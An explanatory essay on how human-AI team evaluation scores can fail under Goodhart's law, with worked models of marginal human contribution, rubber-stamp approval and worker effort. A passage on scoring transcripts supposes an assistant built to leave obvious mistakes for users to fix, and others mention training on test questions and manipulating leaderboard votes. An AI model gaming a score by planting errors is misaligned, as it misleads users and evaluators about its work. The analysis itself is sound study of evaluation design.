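# Goodhart failures in AI systems optimized for human-AI team scores

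## Human-AI team scores and Goodhart's law

A human-AI team score measures how well a person and an AI system do a task together. The usual test of AI is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which the AI works through alone. Some researchers want to judge AI by team results instead, hoping to shift developers from building systems that replace people to building systems that strengthen them.

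The hope depends on the team score tracking what these researchers care about, which is roughly what the person contributes and remains able to do. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is a reason to doubt that it will, because a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people or systems optimize the measure. A team score can rise because the person does better work with the AI's help, but also because the AI has become good enough to do everything while the person watches.

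Advocates call the human-AI pair a "centaur", a term from chess. After a computer had beaten him, the world champion Garry Kasparov urged people to treat chess engines as partners. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) recounts his observation that the human's role changed as engines improved. At first the person supplied the strategy and the engine supplied the tactics. Later the person moved towards "quality control", checking that the engine's moves fitted the plan, a change that a record of the pair's wins would not have shown.

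### The parts of a centaur evaluation

In a centaur evaluation, a person and an AI solve a task together and an evaluator scores their joint result. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page *AI should not be an imitation game* describes three required parts of this kind of evaluation and one optional part.

The first part is the human. The organizer decides who participates and how much training they may have. Developers might bring their own people, the organizer might recruit crowd workers, or a simulated person might stand in. The interface determines what each partner can see and do, and how they submit their work. The score is based on the outcome, and may also depend on the process, the time taken and the number of tokens used (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). Transcripts of the interaction are optional, but they help researchers find out why a team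 failed and can teach other users better ways of working.

Each of these choices affects what the score means. If developers bring their own people, the score partly measures their recruiting. People will also behave differently if the interface has a button that accepts the AI's whole answer than if they have to write the solution themselves.

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a working example for programming. The participants were 45 computer science students and recent graduates, all regular users of AI coding tools. Working in a standard browser-based programming environment, each participant did two tasks with GitHub Copilot and two without, with an hour for each task. A solution passed only if it met every hidden test. The system also logged what participants did, so experts could examine how the better performers had worked.

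### The case for testing teams

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, want machine-learning researchers to use centaur evaluations much more. Their main concern is how tests steer AI development. Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, had already argued that the incentives to automate work are too strong relative to the incentives to help people do it. A benchmark that compares an AI with an unaided human adds to the imbalance, because the AI succeeds by matching the human at the human's own task.

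The Stanford Digital Economy Lab gives two further reasons. Strong models soon all score near the top of exam-style benchmarks, which then no longer distinguish between them. Some qualities, such as whether a user can follow an answer well enough to check it, are also hard to observe in a test without users.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, share the economic worry and call the current practice the "Replacement Paradigm". They put more weight on abilities that solo tests neglect: asking a clarifying question, expressing uncertainty, adapting to a partner's expertise, and helping the partner learn. They cite a finding by Bansal and colleagues (2021) that maximizing an AI's own accuracy can lower the team's performance, because people find a complex model hard to predict and so struggle to judge when to rely on it. They also point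 out that safety researchers already test a person and an AI together when they study whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that testing the model alone would greatly understate the risk.

Kulveit and colleagues propose keeping inexpensive solo benchmarks as a first screen, using simulated partners for quick iteration, and saving real participants for systems close to deployment.

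They propose three groups of metrics. Team task performance covers the quality and novelty of the result, the time and resources spent, and how stable performance is across conditions. Human-centred outcomes cover the person's experience of using the system, what they learn, how much mental effort they spend, whether they rely on the AI when they should, and their sense of control. Collaborative fluency includes how much communication the work requires, how well the partners understand each other, and how they recover from mistakes.

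The team score belongs to the first group. Much of what the advocates want to protect is in the second, which is harder to measure. Kulveit and colleagues concede that the established ways to measure things like trust and mental load require surveys, trained observers or participants who think aloud, and that none of these scales to a leaderboard with hundreds of remote submissions. There is a risk that the task score becomes the headline number because it is the easiest to collect.

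### Six numbers from one test

Suppose people working alone get 60% of a set of tasks right, an AI working alone gets 90%, and people working with the AI get 92%.

| Quantity | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-alone score (H) | What the person scores without the AI | 0.60 |
| AI-alone score (A) | What the AI scores without the person | 0.90 |
| Team score (T) | What they score together | 0.92 |
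| Uplift | T − H | 0.32 |
| Synergy | T − the larger of H and A | 0.02 |
| Marginal human contribution | T − A | 0.02 |

The Stanford page uses "uplift" both for what the AI adds to the person, which is 32 points in the example, and for what the person adds to the AI, which is 2 points. It seems better to distinguish the two, because a vendor could truthfully advertise an uplift of 32 points when a manager deciding whether the task still needs a person would look at the 2 points.

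Synergy equals the marginal human contribution when the AI is the better member of the team, and equals uplift when the person is. In the study by Luo and colleagues, people did better than the AI. Participants passed 18.89% of tasks alone and 31.11% with the assistant, which works out to 17 and 28 of 90 attempts. The AI alone passed 0.67%. Uplift and synergy were therefore both 12.22 percentage points, and the marginal human contribution was 30.44 points.

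That last figure partly reflects how Luo and colleagues chose their tasks. They included a type of task only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of trial instances and each of several leading models solved at most 10%. This requirement kept the AI's score low and so made the human contribution larger. They acknowledge that whether a task needs collaboration depends on the model, and that a better model may solve it alone. The result describes the models available in July 2025.

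Suppose the developer in the example releases a stronger model with A = 0.96. If people learn not to change its answers, T is also 0.96. The team score rises by 4 points and uplift grows to 0.36, while the marginal human contribution falls to zero.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, Goodhart observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Campbell's law is the closely related claim that the more heavily decision-makers use a social indicator, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it was supposed to monitor. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can break the link between a goal and a proxy for it. For a team score, the proxy is T and the goal is that people contribute and stay capable.

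Regressional Goodhart is the simplest kind. If the proxy equals the goal plus noise, choosing the highest proxy value also selects for favorable noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. Similarly, an evaluator who tests twenty assistants, each with a small group of people, and keeps the top scorer has probably picked one that was paired with unusually able people. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact metric. It is also fairly mild, because a higher score still indicates a better system, though the true difference is smaller than the difference in scores.

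In extremal Goodhart, selection moves into a range where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind gauges that read too low once the wind exceeds their design limits. When an AI gets half its answers wrong, a team needs an attentive person to score 0.95. Once the AI scores 0.95 alone, the highest-scoring teams may be those in which the person changes nothing.

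Causal Goodhart arises when someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) illustrates it with answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, but a system that optimizes for length will produce longer answers that are no better. Similarly, high-scoring teams may often include a person who understands the problem, but a developer who raises the score by having the AI supply finished solutions does not improve anyone's understanding.

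Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals. If a developer is allowed to bring its own people to the test, it can send experts it has trained to recognize the AI's typical errors, and buyers will then credit the product with the experts' skill. Manheim and Garrabrant class the "cobra effect" as adversarial Goodhart. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal story that British officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them.

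The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful and that the regressional case hardly seems to be what the original law was about. The first objection has some force for team scores, since "adversarial" would cover both the coached experts and a lab that quietly shifts all the work to the AI. The mechanisms also overlap in practice. A stronger model can raise T through a causal path that bypasses the person and thereby push the score into the extremal range.

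In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) model the proxy as the sum of the goal and a discrepancy, and work out what happens to the goal as one requires ever higher proxy values. In the benign case, the goal keeps rising to its maximum even though proxy and goal are no longer correlated among the very high scorers. In the weak case, the goal stays below a ceiling that is lower than its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum.

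The result depends on how the goal and the discrepancy are distributed and how they are related. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the outcome is benign. For instance, when the two are independent and the goal has three times the variance, about three quarters of an extreme score reflects the goal. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, very large discrepancies are much more common than very large values of the goal, and large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is small. The expected value of the goal then shrinks towards zero as the score grows.

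A team score splits exactly in this way:

T = (T − A) + A

If the marginal human contribution, T − A, stands in for the goal, the discrepancy between the team score T and that goal is the AI-alone score A. On a scale that ends at 1, the person can add at most 1 − A, which is 0.10 when A = 0.90 and 0.01 when A = 0.99. This looks more like the strong case than the benign one, because the surest way to a very high T is a very high A, which leaves the person little to add. It is only an analogy, since the theorems concern quantities that can grow without limit. A developer could also raise both T and the human contribution by holding A fixed and making the AI's answers easier to check. Splitting T into these two parts doesn't predict which path developers will take.

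*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can predict the point at which further optimization becomes harmful. If this is right, a pilot study in which T and human contribution rise together does not guarantee that they will keep doing so under further optimization. But an evaluator who keeps measuring A alongside T can at least notice when they stop rising together.

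### How optimization reaches the score

These effects matter little unless someone optimizes the team score. Advocates of team tests assume that someone will when they argue that benchmarks steer development and that better benchmarks would steer it better. If labs ignored benchmarks, team tests would do little good and nobody would bother to game them.

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) models this steering for benchmarks in general. A designer publishes a score, and a lab directs its effort where it gains the most score for its cost. In the simplest version, each activity has a separate cost that rises with the square of effort, and the lab's effort on an activity is proportional to that activity's effect on the score divided by its cost coefficient.

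The model's result for a team score is discouraging. Suppose a lab can raise T by improving either the AI's solo ability or its ability to draw on the person. Suppose also that a unit of effort on either raises T by the same amount, but that the second has four times the cost coefficient because it requires trials with real people. The lab will then put four times as much effort into solo ability, which will account for four fifths of the gain in T. The numbers are invented, but it seems plausible that solo ability is easier to improve.

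Haupt and colleagues propose to correct such distortions by changing the weights of a benchmark's items. For a single item the best weight is

v = xw / (x + rs)

where w is the item's value to society, x is how readily labs can improve it, s is the noise in the result and r is the lab's aversion to risk. This helps less with a team score, because no weight on T can separate the two paths that lead to it. Noise is a further handicap. People differ in skill and motivation, which makes s large, and if rs is as large as x the best weight is only half of w.

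The proposals for team tests contain little about gaming. Kulveit and colleagues answer six objections, including cost, variation between people and the subjectivity of good collaboration, but none about gaming. They cite Manheim and Garrabrant only to criticize solo benchmarks. They come closest to the issue when they discuss involving people in AI training, where they warn that developers must know that a signal from interaction logs measures what they think it measures before optimizing against it. They then list as an advantage that strong team benchmarks would create an incentive to improve team performance. The Stanford page attributes the rarity of centaur evaluations to cultural habit, expense, inexperience with experiments and the lack of trustworthy simulated humans, and it does not mention gaming either.

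Optimization could reach a team score by four routes, which differ in strength and in how far anyone has taken them.

Training is the most direct way to optimize for a team score, since it adjusts the AI itself to raise the score. Researchers have done this on a small scale. Kulveit and colleagues cite Carroll and colleagues (2019), who optimized agents to cooperate with people in the cooking game Overcooked. Teams with these agents scored far higher than teams with agents that had only practised with copies of themselves. Kulveit and colleagues propose training general-purpose assistants on team results. This would need very many trials, so developers would be tempted to use simulated people. Kulveit and colleagues warn that current simulations probably underrepresent biases, fatigue and emotion, and they would use them mainly for screening and early iteration. An AI trained with a simulated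 partner who never tired could learn to rely on more checking than real users keep up.

A buyer or developer can also choose the existing model with the best team score. Haupt and Brynjolfsson suggest comparing models for this purpose by having many people do a writing or coding task with different models. Companies can already make such comparisons with A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different users and compare the results. Choosing a model this way puts less optimization pressure on the score than training does, because the choice is limited to the models on offer.

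Choosing models by team score could change which one wins. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested models on seven realistic work tasks, both doing the tasks themselves and writing guidance for a weaker worker. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did the task best was not the best helper. On three, the worker did better with no help than with help from any model. This supports the claim that solo ability is a poor guide to helpfulness. However, the worker was an AI model and a panel of AI models judged the results, so the findings are only indirect evidence about people.

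Public leaderboards add competition. The Stanford page proposes them for human-AI teams, but describes the lab's own centaur evaluations as still in preparation. The closest widely used equivalent is Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, where visitors compare answers from different models and vote. Zhao, Rush and Goyal, in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that poor votes could corrupt its rankings even if they were only 10% of the total. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* demonstrates a deliberate attack, in which someone identifies the model behind an answer and votes accordingly. Arena visitors judge the models rather than work with them, so a team leaderboard with objective scoring would avoid these attacks. It would still be exposed to the tactics that Haupt and colleagues list for ordinary benchmarks, such as publishing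 only favourable results or training on the test questions.

Finally, the score could become a target for the person if employers hired, promoted or paid people according to how well they score with an AI. Luo and colleagues foresee this use of their benchmark and urge extreme caution, because such a metric may be biased and may miss much of what makes a good engineer. They raise it as a possible misuse and do not report any employer doing it. Such a policy would give the person the same incentive as the developer. A worker whose pay depends on T loses money whenever she replaces a correct answer from the AI with a wrong one of her own, and earns nothing extra for understanding a task that the AI has already got right.

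## What counts as a genuine human contribution

T − A measures improvement in the result, which is only one thing people mean by a human contribution. They may also mean that the person worked hard, supplied information or goals that the AI lacked, had the authority to decide, or could have stepped in if the AI had failed. A person can contribute in one of these ways and not in others, so a metric that rewards one may ignore or even penalize another.

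### Five meanings of contribution

A person contributes to a result if it is better than it would have been without her, even if she is no better at the task than the AI. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) describes eight "freestyle" chess tournaments, held between 2005 and 2008 and open to people, programs and teams of both. Teams consistently took the top rank, even though the programs were already superhuman. The human players reported that knowing their machines' relative strengths was an important part of their success.

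This comparison is stricter than the ordinary idea of a cause. Suppose a person and an AI independently find the same bug. The AI would have found it without her, so T − A is zero for that task, yet it seems odd to say that she played no part. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) describes a graded measure for such cases. A party's responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that party. In an election won 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one remaining vote was decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. The person who found the bug gets 1/2, because only the AI's discovery would have to change, while someone who never looked gets zero.

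Effort is the time and attention that a person puts into a task. Its value depends on what it produces, but it is tempting to measure because part of it is easy to observe. The economists Alchian and Demsetz argued in 1972 that finding out what each member adds to a team's output may cost so much that employers pay for measured effort instead. *Marginal Productivity Analysis in Teams* disputes this view.

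A person can also supply something that the AI does not have, such as a fact about a customer or a decision about what to aim for. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a measure of this for text. They start with how surprising the output y would be to a language model that had not seen the person's input x, and calculate what share of that surprise disappears once the model sees the input:

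human contribution = [I(y) − I(y | x)] / I(y)

Here I(y) is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the output, and I(y | x) is the same quantity given the input. If a poem has 200 bits of surprise without the prompt and 150 bits with it, the human contribution is 25%.

Xie and colleagues tested the measure on text that models produced by polishing a full draft or by writing from a summary, a title or a subject, and the measured human contribution fell in that order. Human annotators compared 1,500 pairs of examples whose measured contributions differed by more than 0.1, and their judgments matched the measure about 96% of the time. The formula has no term for quality, so a false statement that the person insists on including can count as much as a true one.

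Authority is the power to accept, change or refuse a result. In British law, having this power in name only is not enough. Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect and has the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter it. Someone who applies the system's outcome without considering whether it is appropriate is not meaningfully involved.

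To step in when the AI fails, a person must be able to notice the failure and do the task without help. A person may have both abilities for years without using either, so these abilities need not affect any output. Kulveit and colleagues suggest testing participants without the AI, on a separate set of problems, before and after a session with it. This would measure their unaided skill, but not whether they would notice a failure.

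### Five hard cases

| Case | Improves the result | Effort | Supplies information or goals | Authority | Can step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs everything | No | Almost none | No | On paper | Unknown |
| Checks carefully, but there is no error | Not this time | Yes | No | Yes | Probably |
| Chooses the goal and does nothing else | Not if the test fixes the goal | Little | Yes | Over the goal | Unknown |
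| Has private knowledge that changes 1 case in 100 | Yes, by 1 point | Varies | Yes | Varies | Unknown |
| Makes corrections that worsen the result | No, T − A is negative | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps poorly |

A person who signs everything has only formal authority. The same problem arises in mathematics when an AI writes a proof and a human puts her name to it. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) grades how thoroughly people have verified such work, and it does not count accepting responsibility for a paper as verification. Even the level it calls author verification requires that the authors or qualified collaborators have checked or reconstructed the whole chain of reasoning. A signature may still matter to a court that needs someone to hold liable, but it does not make the proof more likely to be correct.

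It is harder to judge whether a careful checker has contributed. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) discusses a bodyguard who puts an antidote in his employer's coffee, unaware that the assassin has decided not to poison it. It seems wrong to say that the antidote caused the employer to survive. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) accounts for this by considering what is normal. The antidote would have made a difference only if someone had poisoned the coffee, which people do not usually do. By the same reasoning, checking an AI that is usually wrong would more readily count as a cause of success than checking one that is usually right.

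An employer deciding whether to keep the checker should care more about what the checks achieve on average. Suppose the AI makes an error on 5% of tasks and the checker catches and fixes 80% of them. She adds 4 points to the average score, even though 96% of her checks change nothing. In a session of 20 tasks, there is about a 36% chance that the AI makes no errors, and her results will then be the same as those of someone who approves everything without checking.

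Halpern defines blame using a similar average. If ten marksmen fire and only one has live bullets, but none of them knows which, that one bears full responsibility for the death, while each of the ten bears one tenth of the blame. The checker likewise does not know which answer contains the error, so it seems fair to credit each check with its chance of mattering.

The person who chose the goal may have made the most important decision. Tian and Narayanan treat formulating a problem as a separate stage of research, before solving, verifying and explaining it. A centaur evaluation usually won't measure this contribution, because the organizer chooses the task and gives the same one to the AI working alone. The measure that Xie and colleagues propose would also tend to give the goal-setter little credit if the goal was a short prompt and the output was long, because it measures the amount of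 information rather than how much depended on it.

Private knowledge that changes one case in a hundred adds only 1 point to T. That case might be a patient whose allergy is missing from the record, so a 1-point difference in the average is a poor measure of the possible harm. A test can also miss the contribution entirely, since 100 randomly chosen cases have about a 37% chance of including none in which the knowledge matters.

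Finally, suppose the AI gets 90 of 100 answers right and the person changes 15 of them, fixing 5 and spoiling 10. The team score is 0.85 and the marginal human contribution is −0.05, even though she has worked, exercised her authority and perhaps put much of her own information into the result. If she would have scored 0.60 alone, her uplift is 25 points, so the product appears to help her while she makes its answers worse. If she had fixed 5 and spoiled 5, the team score would have been 0.90, the same as if she had accepted every answer.

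Tian and Narayanan argue that a percentage split between human and machine contributions has no stable meaning. The split can change depending on whether it is measured by time spent, amount of text, originality or importance. For example, a short lemma may remove the main obstacle to a theorem. Contributions also depend on one another. In the programming study by Luo and colleagues, the uplift and the marginal human contribution add up to more than the team score, because some successes needed both partners.

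For judging a team, the most useful definition of a genuine human contribution is probably how much a person improves results on average across the cases she will face, with more serious errors given more weight. This definition credits careful checking and private knowledge, and it counts harmful corrections against the person who makes them. It does not cover choosing goals or being able to carry on when the AI is unavailable, unless the evaluation includes situations that require them. Effort and formal authority seem to matter mainly as means to these ends, though some people would value authority over decisions about their own lives for its own sake.

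### Why output alone cannot reveal contribution

Suppose a metric depends only on the work that a team finally submits. There is a simple argument, which is not a published theorem, that such a metric cannot reliably detect any of the five kinds of contribution:

1. The metric gives equal scores to teams that submit equal outputs.
2. On some tasks, an AI can produce alone the same output that a contributing person and an AI produce together.
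3. A person who merely approves the AI's output leaves it unchanged.
4. On those tasks, a team with an idle person can therefore submit the same output as a team with a contributing person, and the metric gives both teams the same score.

A more sophisticated scoring rule does not help here because the two submissions are identical. Expert graders, hidden tests and detailed rubrics are only useful for distinguishing submissions that differ in quality.

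When teams use different AIs, equal team scores can hide unequal human contributions. Suppose one team has an AI that scores 0.80 alone and a person who raises this to 0.95, while another has an AI that scores 0.95 alone and a person who does nothing. The marginal human contribution is 0.15 in the first team and zero in the second, but a leaderboard shows a tie. If both teams had used the stronger AI and submitted the same work, neither person would have improved the result. They could still differ in how hard they worked, what they knew and whether they could manage without the AI, none of which the score measures. Because the score doesn't separate the person's contribution from the AI's, people can also free-ride, a problem that *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) analyses for groups of people who produce something together.

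Xie and colleagues encounter the same difficulty when they estimate human contribution from a finished text. People can contribute very different amounts and end up with the same text, so the researchers estimate only the minimum that a person must have supplied. Even this requires a model of what the AI would be likely to write, which the text alone doesn't provide. The minimum should be close to zero for a text that the AI could easily have produced unprompted, even if a person wrote every word.

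### Private information, human time and transcripts

The second premise, that the AI could have produced the same output alone, is the most open to dispute. If the person knows something that the AI cannot find out, the AI cannot reliably produce the same output alone, so a good result is evidence that the person contributed. An evaluator could build a whole test from such tasks. The programming tasks that Luo and colleagues chose came close to this. The AI alone passed under 1% of them, so a team could hardly have passed 31% if the person had done nothing. But a good result stops being evidence of the person's contribution if the developer gives the AI access to the missing information or releases a model that can solve the tasks alone.

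The team score does not show how many tasks needed the person. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) divides problems into those the AI can solve alone, those the organization can solve only with human input, and those it cannot solve at all. The team score is the combined share of the first two groups. A score of 0.90 could mean that the AI solves 80% of the problems alone and the person helps with another 10%, or that the AI solves all 90% alone. An evaluator needs the AI-alone score to distinguish these cases.

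Even the difference between the two scores may not show what the person's time is worth. In Ide and Talamàs's basic model, the AI tries every problem first and passes its failures to a person, who spends the same time on each. Computing power is plentiful, so human time is the bottleneck. The value of an additional unit of human time is then

(T − A) / (1 − A)

which is the share of the AI's failures that the person can turn into successes. With A = 0.80 and T = 0.90, she solves half of the problems that reach her. Suppose a better AI brings A to 0.92 and T to 0.98. Her marginal contribution falls from 10 points to 6, but she now solves three quarters of the problems she receives, because the AI has taken over many that used to waste her time. A shrinking human contribution to the average score can therefore go with more valuable human work.

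Another response is to include human time in the score. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab treats team performance as a function of the computing budget and the minutes of human time, and proposes reporting how much an extra minute adds. Suppose the score falls by 0.001 for each minute. A person who spends 30 minutes raising the result from 0.90 to 0.95 gets a net score of 0.920 and rightly beats an idle person who spends one minute approving the 0.90 result and gets 0.899. But if the AI can reach 0.95 alone, the idle person gets 0.949 and wins. That is fine for a manager who wants good work at the lowest cost, but for someone hoping that the metric will encourage human involvement, it is worse than scoring the two people equally.

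Rewarding people for time spent would encourage them to work slowly. The value of an extra minute also differs from the value of taking part at all. If a person supplies a crucial fact in the first five minutes and adds nothing in the next 25, her last minute has no value, even though the team would have failed without her.

Evaluators could score the transcript as well. The metric would then depend on more than the output, so the argument would no longer apply. But participants and developers can optimize the transcript too. A participant can ask questions whose answers she does not need, and a developer can build an assistant that leaves an obvious mistake for the user to correct. Real work can also leave little trace in the transcript. A person who reads an answer closely, finds it correct and accepts it may leave almost the same record as one who waits a few minutes and clicks "approve"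 without reading the answer.

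## Why approving without checking can be the best strategy

A person who approves an AI's answers without checking them may have judged correctly that checking is not worth her time, though she may also be lazy or trust the AI too much. If she judged correctly, warnings and training would do little good, because she is not making a mistake. A developer who wants a higher team score may find that improving the AI raises the score far more than helping her check its answers. When the person gains nothing by checking and the developer gains almost nothing by helping her check, they are in a rubber-stamp equilibrium, where neither has a reason to change strategy alone.

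### A model of one checker

A small model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses the same formulas for an example in its theory of how to pay people who check AI output.

An AI gets a task wrong with probability p. When it does, the person catches and fixes the error with probability e, which she chooses by deciding how carefully to look. Her care costs her e²/2, so each further increase costs more than the last. She earns R for each correct result and never spoils a correct answer. The result is wrong only if the AI errs and she misses the error, so the team score is

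T = 1 − p(1 − e)

Her expected payoff is RT − e²/2. Raising e slightly brings in an extra Rp per unit and costs an extra e per unit, so she does best by choosing

e = Rp

The AI alone scores A = 1 − p, which makes the marginal human contribution

T − A = pe = Rp²

Her net benefit from checking is what she earns from the errors she catches minus the cost of her care, or R²p²/2. With R = 1, the model gives these results:

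| | p = 0.2 | p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-alone score (A) | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Share of errors she catches (e) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Team score (T) | 0.84 | 0.9804 |
| Marginal human contribution | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Her net benefit from checking | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

When the AI's errors become ten times rarer, the human reviewer has a tenth as many to catch and catches a tenth as large a share of them, so her contribution becomes a hundred times smaller.

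So far she always checks a little. But real checking usually takes some effort to start, such as opening the source documents or working out what the question was. Suppose this effort subtracts 0.001 per task from her net benefit. At p = 0.2 her net benefit before this subtraction is 0.02, so she still checks as much as before. At p = 0.02 it is only 0.0002, so she stops checking and the team score equals the AI's own. She stops once the error rate falls below about 0.045.

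Whether this is a problem depends on what R leaves out. R measures what a correct result is worth to her, including any blame she avoids and any pride she takes in the work. If it matches what a correct result is worth to everyone affected, she is right to stop checking, because her time is worth more than avoiding the errors. But suppose a correct result is worth 50 to a patient or an employer and only 1 to her. At p = 0.02, the ideal catch rate from their point of view would be 50 × 0.02 = 1, which means she should catch every error, but she doesn't look for any.

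### The developer's choice

The same formula shows what a developer gains by improving the person or the AI. With no fixed cost, p = 0.02 and e = 0.02, a small rise in the person's catch rate is worth 0.02 per unit, because it matters only when the AI errs. A small fall in the AI's error rate is worth 0.98 per unit, because she would have missed nearly all of those errors. She will check a little less carefully as the AI improves, but this only reduces the 0.98 to 0.96.

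Removing the last few errors from a strong model may be much more expensive than linking each claim to its source, which might make errors much easier to spot. But the fixed cost of checking makes even this a poor investment. Suppose the person has stopped checking, and the developer lowers the cost of care from e²/2 to a fraction of that. She won't start again until the fraction falls below one fifth, so smaller improvements add nothing to the score. At one fifth she would catch 10% of errors, which raises T from 0.980 to 0.982. The developer could get the same increase by cutting the AI's error rate from 0.020 to 0.018.

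### Shared output and hidden effort

In 1982, the economist Holmstrom analysed a similar problem in teams of people. Each person chooses how hard to work, nobody can observe their effort, and pay can depend only on the team's total output. If the team must divide exactly what it produces, each member has a reason to free-ride. Suppose two partners split their output equally, each unit of effort adds 1 to the output, and an effort of e costs the partner who makes it e²/2. Because each receives only half of what she adds, she chooses an effort of 0.5, although both would be better off if each chose 1.

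Holmstrom's remedy is a principal, an outsider who runs a payment scheme that does not always pay the team its full output. In the example, the principal could pay out everything if output reached 2 and keep everything otherwise. A partner who worked slightly less would then lose her whole share. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, points out that such contracts produce the ideal effort when people are risk-neutral, but not always when they are risk-averse.

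A joint result also hides the effort of a person who works with an AI. Unlike a human teammate, the AI takes no share of her pay, so she may receive the full reward for every correct answer. She may still do very little, because the result hardly depends on her. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes this as a free-riding effect, in which better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks. In the paper's model, this effect raises the worker's "rents", the extra pay an employer must offer to make shirking unattractive. Better AI can therefore make a worker more expensive to motivate even though she is less necessary.

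### When a better AI makes a worse team

In the worked model, improving p from 0.2 to 0.02 lowers the human contribution but still raises the team score. In some economic models, an improvement can lower the team score too.

In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) consider an organization that must choose among projects and decide whether a human or an AI has the final say. The AI learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the human does so with a probability equal to her effort, e. She puts in less effort as E rises. She also puts in less when the AI has authority, because her findings then matter only if the AI finds nothing. Suppose E is 0.8, the human's preferred project is worth 1 to her, the AI's preferred project is worth half that to her, and effort e again reduces her payoff by e²/2. She then chooses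 an effort of 0.6 if she has authority and 0.2 if the AI has it.

If the human and the organization want the same project and the AI has authority, the organization's payoff is E + (1 − E)², as a fraction of the best possible payoff. This is the earlier worked model with p = 1 − E and R = 1. A useless AI gives a payoff of 1, because the human does all the work and always succeeds. An AI that succeeds half the time gives 0.75, and only a perfect AI brings the payoff back to 1.

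Athey and colleagues conclude that an organization may deliberately choose a less reliable AI than it could have. It might also choose an "antagonistic" AI, biased towards projects that the human dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid its recommendations. Neither choice makes sense if her effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality or if her goals are too far from the organization's. When either does make sense, a developer could raise a team score by making the AI worse, which advocates of team tests did not intend.

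Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, reaches a similar result for hiring, which he then tested on professional recruiters. A recruiter sees a signal from an AI about whether a candidate is good. She can follow it, or pay a cost C to learn the truth for certain. She pays only when the signal leaves her unsure enough, meaning that the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. A more precise AI leaves her unsure less often. The following figures come from putting C = 0.2 into his formulas and assuming that half the candidates are good:

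| Precision of the AI | AI alone | Candidates she investigates | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no information) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 96.3% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 12% | 97.8% |

Replacing a useless AI with one that is right 75% of the time lowers joint accuracy by 4 points, but the recruiter is still better off because she investigates 40% fewer candidates. If a correct decision is worth 1 to her, her payoff after subtracting effort rises from 0.80 to 0.84.

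The perfect score with a useless AI depends on assuming that effort guarantees a right answer. Dell'Acqua calls this a simplification, and says that with imperfect effort the curve of accuracy against AI precision would be J-shaped instead of U-shaped, with accuracy dipping at first and then climbing above its starting point. The dip may be small or absent. If full effort in the worked model catches only 80% of errors and R = 1, the team score is 0.64 when the AI is always wrong, dips to 0.61 when it is wrong 78% of the time, and then rises as the AI improves. If full effort catches only 70%, every improvement in the AI raises the team score. A better AI makes a worse team only if the person could do very well by trying hard and the AI is good enough that she stops trying.

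In all these models, an AI that is already right 98% of the time is past the dip in team score, so improving it further raises the score while the person does less and less.

### The price of vigilance

An employer who wants more checking could pay more for correct results. In the worked model, keeping the catch rate at e requires R = e/p. Suppose the employer wants the person to catch 20% of errors:

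| AI error rate | Reward per correct result | Expected pay per task | Errors caught per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.84 | 400 |
| 0.02 | 10 | 9.84 | 40 |
| 0.002 | 100 | 99.84 | 4 |

Each time the AI becomes ten times more reliable, the employer pays the reviewer more than ten times as much for a tenth as many corrections. Almost all of her pay is for answers that the AI got right.

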